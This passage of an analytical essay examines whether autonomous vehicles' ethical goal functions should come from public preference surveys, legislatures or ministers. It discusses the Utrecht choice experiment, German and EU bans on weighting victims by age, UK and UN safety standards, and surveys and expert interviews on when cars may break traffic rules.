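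1. Road users reasonably disagree about how to weigh harm, law and age, and better surveys won't end the disagreement.
2. A rule that binds them all needs a justification that people on different sides can accept.
3. Being close to the average opinion doesn't provide one.
4. Therefore, the rule's legitimacy depends on the reasons for it and the procedure behind it.

Public-reason liberalism, a tradition in political philosophy that draws on Rawls, takes this approach. Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Derek Leben applied the idea to cars in 2017 with an algorithm that predicts what self-interested people would agree to if they didn't know how they would fare in a crash.

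Suppose a car has two options, each of which endangers six people. With the first, one person has a 10 per cent chance of survival and the other five have 95 per cent each. With the second, everyone has a 60 per cent chance. Someone behind the veil, who might turn out to be any of the six, has an average chance of about 81 per cent with the first option. A person who wants the best odds would therefore choose the first, while a person who wants to avoid the worst position would choose the second. Robinson makes the general point that people can dispute what anyone would rationally choose behind the veil, and how much a hypothetical agreement should count against what people actually want.

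Robinson's account explains why no single method has been generally accepted. If two people disagree about whether a cinema is open, their beliefs are evidence, and it makes sense to work out who is probably right. If one wants to ski and the other to snorkel, neither is mistaken and they need a compromise. Moral disagreement could call for either response, or for applying a moral theory regardless of what the people involved think. Averaging people's weights usually looks like a compromise, but it can also be justified by treating their views as evidence about which weights are correct, as the example of Anna and Bram shows.

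People can also disagree about how to settle their disagreement. Suppose the public is divided over compulsory seatbelts, and the government proposes a compromise, such as a small fine. Some people may object that questions of life and death shouldn't be settled by compromise. Putting that objection to a vote would assume that voting is the right way to settle it. Robinson concludes that designers have to start somewhere and should choose the method with the least moral risk, which depends on how likely a moral mistake is and how much would be lost by making it. This is sensible advice, but people with different values will disagree about how large the loss is. Robinson accepts that minimising moral risk doesn't clearly favour any of the three responses.

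Surveys can still contribute to a political process. All participants in the Utrecht choice experiment said a car should always consider physical harm, so a legislature could start from that agreement and spend its time on age and legality. It would learn more from the full spread of answers than from the averages, because it needs to know who would object and how strongly. Discussion might then produce agreement on some of these questions, but Robinson expects it to help only as a first step, since some disagreement will remain.

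The written explanations may be the most useful part of the data for deciding a vehicle's ethics. Respondents to the campus survey often said that people with disabilities deserve extra protection because they are less able to get out of the car's way. People with very different moral outlooks can accept this reason, but they are less likely to accept that a father matters more than a single man, even if a majority said so.

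### Whether the function can remain descriptive

The Utrecht and TNO researchers could reply that most of these objections don't apply to their work, because it only describes what people think. Gros and colleagues present augmented utilitarianism as "a descriptive and explanatory framework" and leave the choice of attributes to the legislator.

This division of labour is coherent. An election count only records how many votes each candidate received, and the constitution gives the winner the right to govern. Similarly, researchers could report how much weight the people they consulted give to legality, and a legislature could order manufacturers to use that weight. The legislature's decision would then supply the "ought" that Kim and colleagues find missing.

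The paper gives two accounts of who makes the decision. It first calls the experiencer, the person who judges the scenarios, "a flexible moral authority" who fills in the normative aspects. Later, the moral authority is a governing body that appoints the experiencers. The experiencers' ratings bind the legislature under the first account but are only advice, which it may reject, under the second. Leaving the choice of attributes to the legislature fits the second account. That account also answers more of the objections, because a legislature can discount prejudice, hear from people outside the sample and give reasons.

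The researchers also made normative judgements before any legislature was involved. Most of the attributes are based on biomedical ethics, which includes principles about what people owe one another, and the researchers wanted to keep arrival time despite its low rating. To support a separate function for critical situations, they cite ethical rules that doctors proposed for rationing treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic, such as giving priority to the worst off and treating people equally. The researchers may have good reasons for these choices, but a legislature that received only the finished weights might mistake them for public opinion.

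Once the function steers cars, it may also change the opinions it describes. People who have spent years among cars that never mount the kerb may come to find a car on the pavement outrageous, and rate legality higher in the next survey. The researchers would record this as a change in society's values, although their earlier weights had helped to cause it. The feedback loop would still keep the function up to date, but the public's agreement with the cars would become weaker evidence that the original weights were right.

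Gros and colleagues also expect some people to disagree with what the cars do, even if the cars follow a "rational and ethically justifiable framework". They propose public engagement and education "to align societal expectations with AV ethics". Education is reasonable if people misunderstand how the cars work. But if people understand and still object, their objection is part of what the goal function is supposed to describe, so a descriptive approach would require the researchers to revise the function rather than try to change the public's expectations.

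## What law and regulators leave for ratings to decide

Legislatures have already answered some of the questions that the Utrecht and TNO researchers put to the public, and their answers limit what a goal function may do. If the law forbids a manoeuvre, the car has to choose among the others, however well the forbidden one would have scored. If the law forbids the use of an attribute, the score has to stay the same when only that attribute changes. With both kinds of rule in place, the car's task becomes:

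choose x from L to maximise Σᵢ wᵢ · uᵢ(Aᵢ(x)), with wᵢ = 0 for every attribute i in B

Here L is the set of manoeuvres the law permits, and B is the set of attributes it bars. The weights matter only within these limits, so public support for a barred attribute does not affect the result. The legality attribute in the Utrecht function is much weaker than these limits, because other attributes can outweigh it.

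### Age in German law

Participants in the choice experiment gave a victim's age a significant weight in critical situations. Suppose a car can either stay within the law and severely injure a 30-year-old, or briefly enter a bus lane and severely injure an 85-year-old. With everything else equal, the first option loses 1.77 points for age and the second loses 1.71 for legality, so the car enters the bus lane and hits the 85-year-old. If the law forbids counting age, the first option loses nothing, so the car stays in its lane and hits the 30-year-old.

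Rule 9 of the code in the *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving Report* (2017), written by an expert commission for Germany's federal transport ministry (BMVI), prohibits distinctions by personal features when an accident is unavoidable. A summary by iMOVE Australia, a transport research centre, lists these features as "age, gender, physical or mental constitution". The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

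An ethics code doesn't bind manufacturers by itself. In August 2017, the federal government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's briefing *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. A 2021 amendment to the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), Germany's road traffic act, made part of the code binding. Section 1e requires a system that avoids and reduces harm. If the car can't avoid harming one protected interest or another, such as life or property, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, the system may not give further weight to personal characteristics.

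Gros and colleagues mention that German law prohibits favouring younger people, but the paper they cite is about the ethics code, not the statute. The difference matters because the statute applies only when danger to human life is unavoidable. In ordinary driving, Germany's traffic regulations require drivers to take special care around children, older people and people who need help. The non-critical coefficients fit this requirement badly because they give someone aged 20 to 49 slightly more protection than someone over 80.

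Deleting the age coefficient also doesn't remove every effect of age. A car that predicts injuries may predict worse ones for an older person from the same impact, and section 1e doesn't specify whether using that prediction counts as weighting by a personal characteristic. It is similarly unclear whether a car may use perceived vulnerability, which respondents to the campus survey rated highly, because the German code lists physical constitution among the features a car may not use.

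The public probably wouldn't have chosen this ban. Only 12 per cent of participants in the choice experiment said a car should never consider fair innings, although some were uneasy about it and unsure how to apply it. But a ban on discrimination is partly meant to protect people from what a majority would accept, so a lack of support in a survey isn't a strong argument against it.

### Standards in the EU, the UK and the UN

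The EU adopted a similar ban in 2022 in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. When a risk to the life of one person or another is unavoidable, the regulation forbids weighting by personal characteristics. It also forbids putting the lives of people outside the vehicle second to the lives of those inside. A car that always protected its passengers would break this rule, even though participants in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues preferred to buy such a car.

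The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more general. To authorise a vehicle as self-driving, the government must be satisfied that it can travel safely and legally, and the Act defines "legally" as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Ministers must also publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for safer roads overall. The government called for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

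UN rules also use a good human driver as the benchmark. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, describe UN guidelines that model how a "competent and careful" driver would react when another vehicle cuts in or brakes ahead. The measures include the time gap to the vehicle in front and the time left before a collision. Suryana and colleagues point out that these cases are ethically straightforward, because everyone benefits if the car avoids the crash. UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which they planned to adopt in June 2026. The draft relies on a safety case, which is a manufacturer's structured, evidence-based argument that its system is safe enough.

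None of these rules requires weights drawn from public preferences, and none prohibits them as long as the vehicle meets the safety standard and the weights don't use a barred characteristic. The UK Act comes closest to giving the public a role, because ministers must consult organisations that represent road users, among others, when they prepare the safety principles. Those organisations could submit survey results, but ministers wouldn't have to turn them into weights.

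A safety standard leaves many choices open. Two cars could both be as safe as a careful and competent driver, but one might leave more room for cyclists and the other more for pedestrians. Someone still has to decide which is better.

### A goal function set by ministers

Reed and colleagues proposed in 2021 that public bodies make these decisions. An international body, such as the UN's forum for road traffic safety, would agree on a common framework for goal functions. A national ministry would then set the values, and an elected minister would answer for them. Researchers would first develop a function and test it in simulation, with comments from the public and other interested groups. The ministry would revise it later based on how vehicles behaved on the road.

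Cars would switch functions when they crossed a border, and their owners couldn't change the settings. Manufacturers could still offer a sportier or more comfortable ride within the function's limits. Reed and colleagues reject the "ethical knob", a proposal to let a car's occupants choose between altruistic, impartial and egoistic modes. They argue that a passenger who chose the egoistic mode could cause the death of a pedestrian whom the car might otherwise have saved. Manufacturers would also have to decide what each mode meant, so they would still be making ethical decisions.

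In some places, the proposal gives ministers more freedom than they now have. The Dutch government, for example, couldn't ask for age to be given weight in life-threatening situations without conflicting with the EU regulation, even if a survey showed that the Dutch public wanted this.

The consultation that Reed and colleagues review also suggests that ministers might sometimes prefer a fixed limit to a weight. Some respondents would let a car exceed the speed limit for no more than 5 or 10 seconds, or to finish overtaking before it met oncoming traffic. Others feared that any tolerance would become the speed limit in practice. With a cap on duration, the weights could affect whether the car sped up to avoid a collision, but not whether it kept speeding for a minute to save time.

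### What the UK public was asked

The 2021 proposal didn't explain how to collect the public's input. Reed, Houghton and colleagues made a first attempt in *Self-driving but guided by people* (2023), using a self-driving city bus as their example. They recruited people online in late 2022, mostly through Facebook, and analysed 1,502 responses to 30 statements. Respondents rated their agreement from 0 to 10. The researchers also held two workshops in London with a total of 15 people.

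| What the bus should do | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Not break road rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
| Break road rules to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
| Take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even if this risks injuring passengers | 6.96 |
| Put its passengers first in an unavoidable collision with another vehicle | 5.23 |
| Take more risks to make up lost time | 3.39 |

Respondents therefore accepted rule-breaking to prevent a crash but not to prevent a delay. An additive function with a single weight for legality could produce both answers, because a collision is much worse than a delay. A law that allowed exceptions only to prevent injury could also produce them. The ratings don't show which of the two people would prefer, but they would lead to different decisions if enough small delays could add up to outweigh an offence.

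Reed and colleagues also used the ratings to estimate the importance of eight factors, including safety, trust, legality and cost. Agreeing with a statement counted for some factors and against others. For example, agreeing that the bus should avoid the pedestrian counted for the safety of others and against the safety of passengers. Trust scored highest and cost lowest. Legality also scored low, but when workshop participants ranked the factors directly, they put it third, behind trust and the safety of others.

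The choice of statements probably explains much of this difference. Several set legality against avoiding a collision or making way for an emergency vehicle, and most people would accept some illegality in those cases. If the researchers had written more statements about breaking rules for convenience, legality would have scored higher without any change in public opinion. The trade-offs in the factor scores therefore depend on which cases the researchers chose, a weakness that relevance ratings share.

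The study also lists "ethical red lines", principles that seemed to have broad support. They say that self-driving vehicles should make roads safer, operate within a clear legal framework, protect all road users equally, and not take risks to save time or money. Sharing data with insurers and the police would be acceptable if it complied with privacy law. Equal protection had less support than the term "red line" suggests, since workshop participants disagreed about whether the bus should treat people differently according to their vulnerability, and one considered road users who broke the law "fair game". The workshops had 15 participants, so they were better suited to finding such disagreements than to establishing a consensus.

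### The feedback loop and what has been tried

Gros and colleagues want to revise the goal function continually through the socio-technological feedback loop, which consists of four connected loops:

- In the governance loop, regulators keep the vehicle's rules within legal and moral limits and adapt them as expectations change.
- In the design loop, researchers and designers turn public preferences into rules for the vehicle's behaviour.
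- In the development loop, engineers build the system and check that it meets its specification and the relevant legal and ethical standards.
- In the operation loop, operators configure the system for a particular setting, adapt it during use, and report problems back to the people responsible for the other loops.

So far, the Utrecht group has tried only part of the design loop. It has collected ratings and choices and estimated coefficients from them. In December 2025, Gros and colleagues still described implementing the whole loop as a next step. No regulator has adopted their function, and no car has driven with it.

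In the next planned test, a simulation, participants would watch how a car behaves under the current function and learn which attributes took priority and why. If they consistently disagreed with decisions about responsibility or legality, for example, the researchers might add missing attributes or interactions between attributes. This would be a much better test than the 63.8 per cent predictive accuracy, because people would judge the function's decisions. But the researchers don't specify how much disagreement should lead to a change, or who would decide when participants disagreed with one another.

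The work on age also shows why governance has to come before design. The researchers estimated a weight for age in critical situations three years after the EU barred weighting by personal characteristics when lives are at stake. This does no harm in a feasibility study, where it is useful to learn what people would choose without the ban. For a function meant for real cars, though, a legal check at the start would have ruled out age and left room in the experiment for another attribute, such as perceived vulnerability in ordinary driving.

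### What companies and experts rely on

Public preferences have had little visible influence on the companies that build these vehicles. *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) examined 86 documents from 29 companies with permits to test automated vehicles in California. The most common ethical topic was safety and cybersecurity. None of the companies addressed fairness, discrimination or dilemmas in which a car must choose whom to harm. Nuro came closest, writing that in an unavoidable collision its delivery vehicle, which carries no people, could put the safety of humans ahead of its contents.

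The companies mostly proposed to follow traffic rules, avoid collisions and record enough data to determine who was responsible. Mobileye, which Intel owns, mathematically defined dangerous situations and the proper response to them, so that a car following its model would never cause an accident. Intel claimed that such a car would always brake in time for a pedestrian unless the person was running "super-humanly fast". A model like this can be used to determine who was at fault without specifying how a car should distribute risk among people who have done nothing wrong.

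Martinho and colleagues describe this as a strategy of minimising liability. They also discuss an argument that liability can push a manufacturer away from the choice that saves the most lives. If the manufacturer programs a car to swerve and hit fewer people, a court might find that it deliberately targeted those people and award punitive damages. If the car stays on course, more people may die but the manufacturer may pay less. Martinho and colleagues consider the argument legally simplistic, but it shows that the law can influence a car's choices without forbidding any of them.

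The companies wrote these documents in 2020 or earlier for investors, customers and regulators. They are evidence of what the industry was willing to state publicly at the time, but the software may have worked differently.

Specialists seem more willing than companies to let a car break traffic rules. Suryana and colleagues interviewed 12 academics and six people from industry about an automated car that comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger will reach an important meeting on time if the car keeps its current speed. Several interviewees thought the car should overtake, because staying behind could disrupt traffic, make the cyclist uncomfortable and increase the risk of an accident. Only one, a specialist in automated vehicle law, explicitly argued that it should stay behind.

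The experts treated safety as essential and compliance with the law as conditional. But they disagreed about whether it was safer to follow the cyclist or overtake, so safety alone didn't determine what the vehicle should do. Many also expected a human driver to lose patience and take over, which wouldn't be possible in a vehicle without a driver.

The British survey included almost the same case. Its example of breaking the rules to avoid holding up traffic was a bus crossing double white lines to overtake a cyclist travelling at 14 miles per hour. About 41 per cent of respondents completely agreed that the bus should not do this, and the mean agreement was 7.68 out of 10. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the survey gave avoiding a delay as the reason for overtaking, while the experts could think of others. Still, a developer who relied on the experts might build a car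 that breaks a rule most of the public wants it to follow.

### Three uses for ratings

Ratings can help find attributes that designers have missed. Suryana and colleagues sorted the experts' reasons into 13 categories, including passenger comfort, courtesy, local driving customs and smooth traffic flow. None of these was among the ten attributes in the campus survey. Researchers could ask the public to rate them, and a legislature could then check the resulting list against the law. Researchers would only need to know how many people consider an attribute relevant and why, so the points on the scale wouldn't have to be equally spaced.

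Ratings can also test whether people accept a rule. A ministry could show people a car that stays behind a slow cyclist for several minutes, explain the overtaking rule that keeps it there, and count how many find this unacceptable. If most do, the ministry might reconsider the rule. It should be slower to abandon a rule that protects a minority, such as the ban on weighting lives by age, and might explain the rule better if few people accept it.

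Finally, public preferences can help choose between lawful manoeuvres that all meet the safety standard. Suppose the road has no double lines, and the car can either pass the cyclist now with adequate room or wait ten seconds and pass with more. Relevance ratings could show that people want the car to consider both the cyclist's comfort and the passenger's time. Researchers would then need trade-off questions or a choice experiment to find out how long people think the car should wait to leave the extra room.

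Mistakes in the weights matter less here than in an emergency, because the law and the safety standard have already excluded the worst options. The mistakes could still add up if every car made the same choice thousands of times a day, so a regulator would have to monitor who bears the extra risk.
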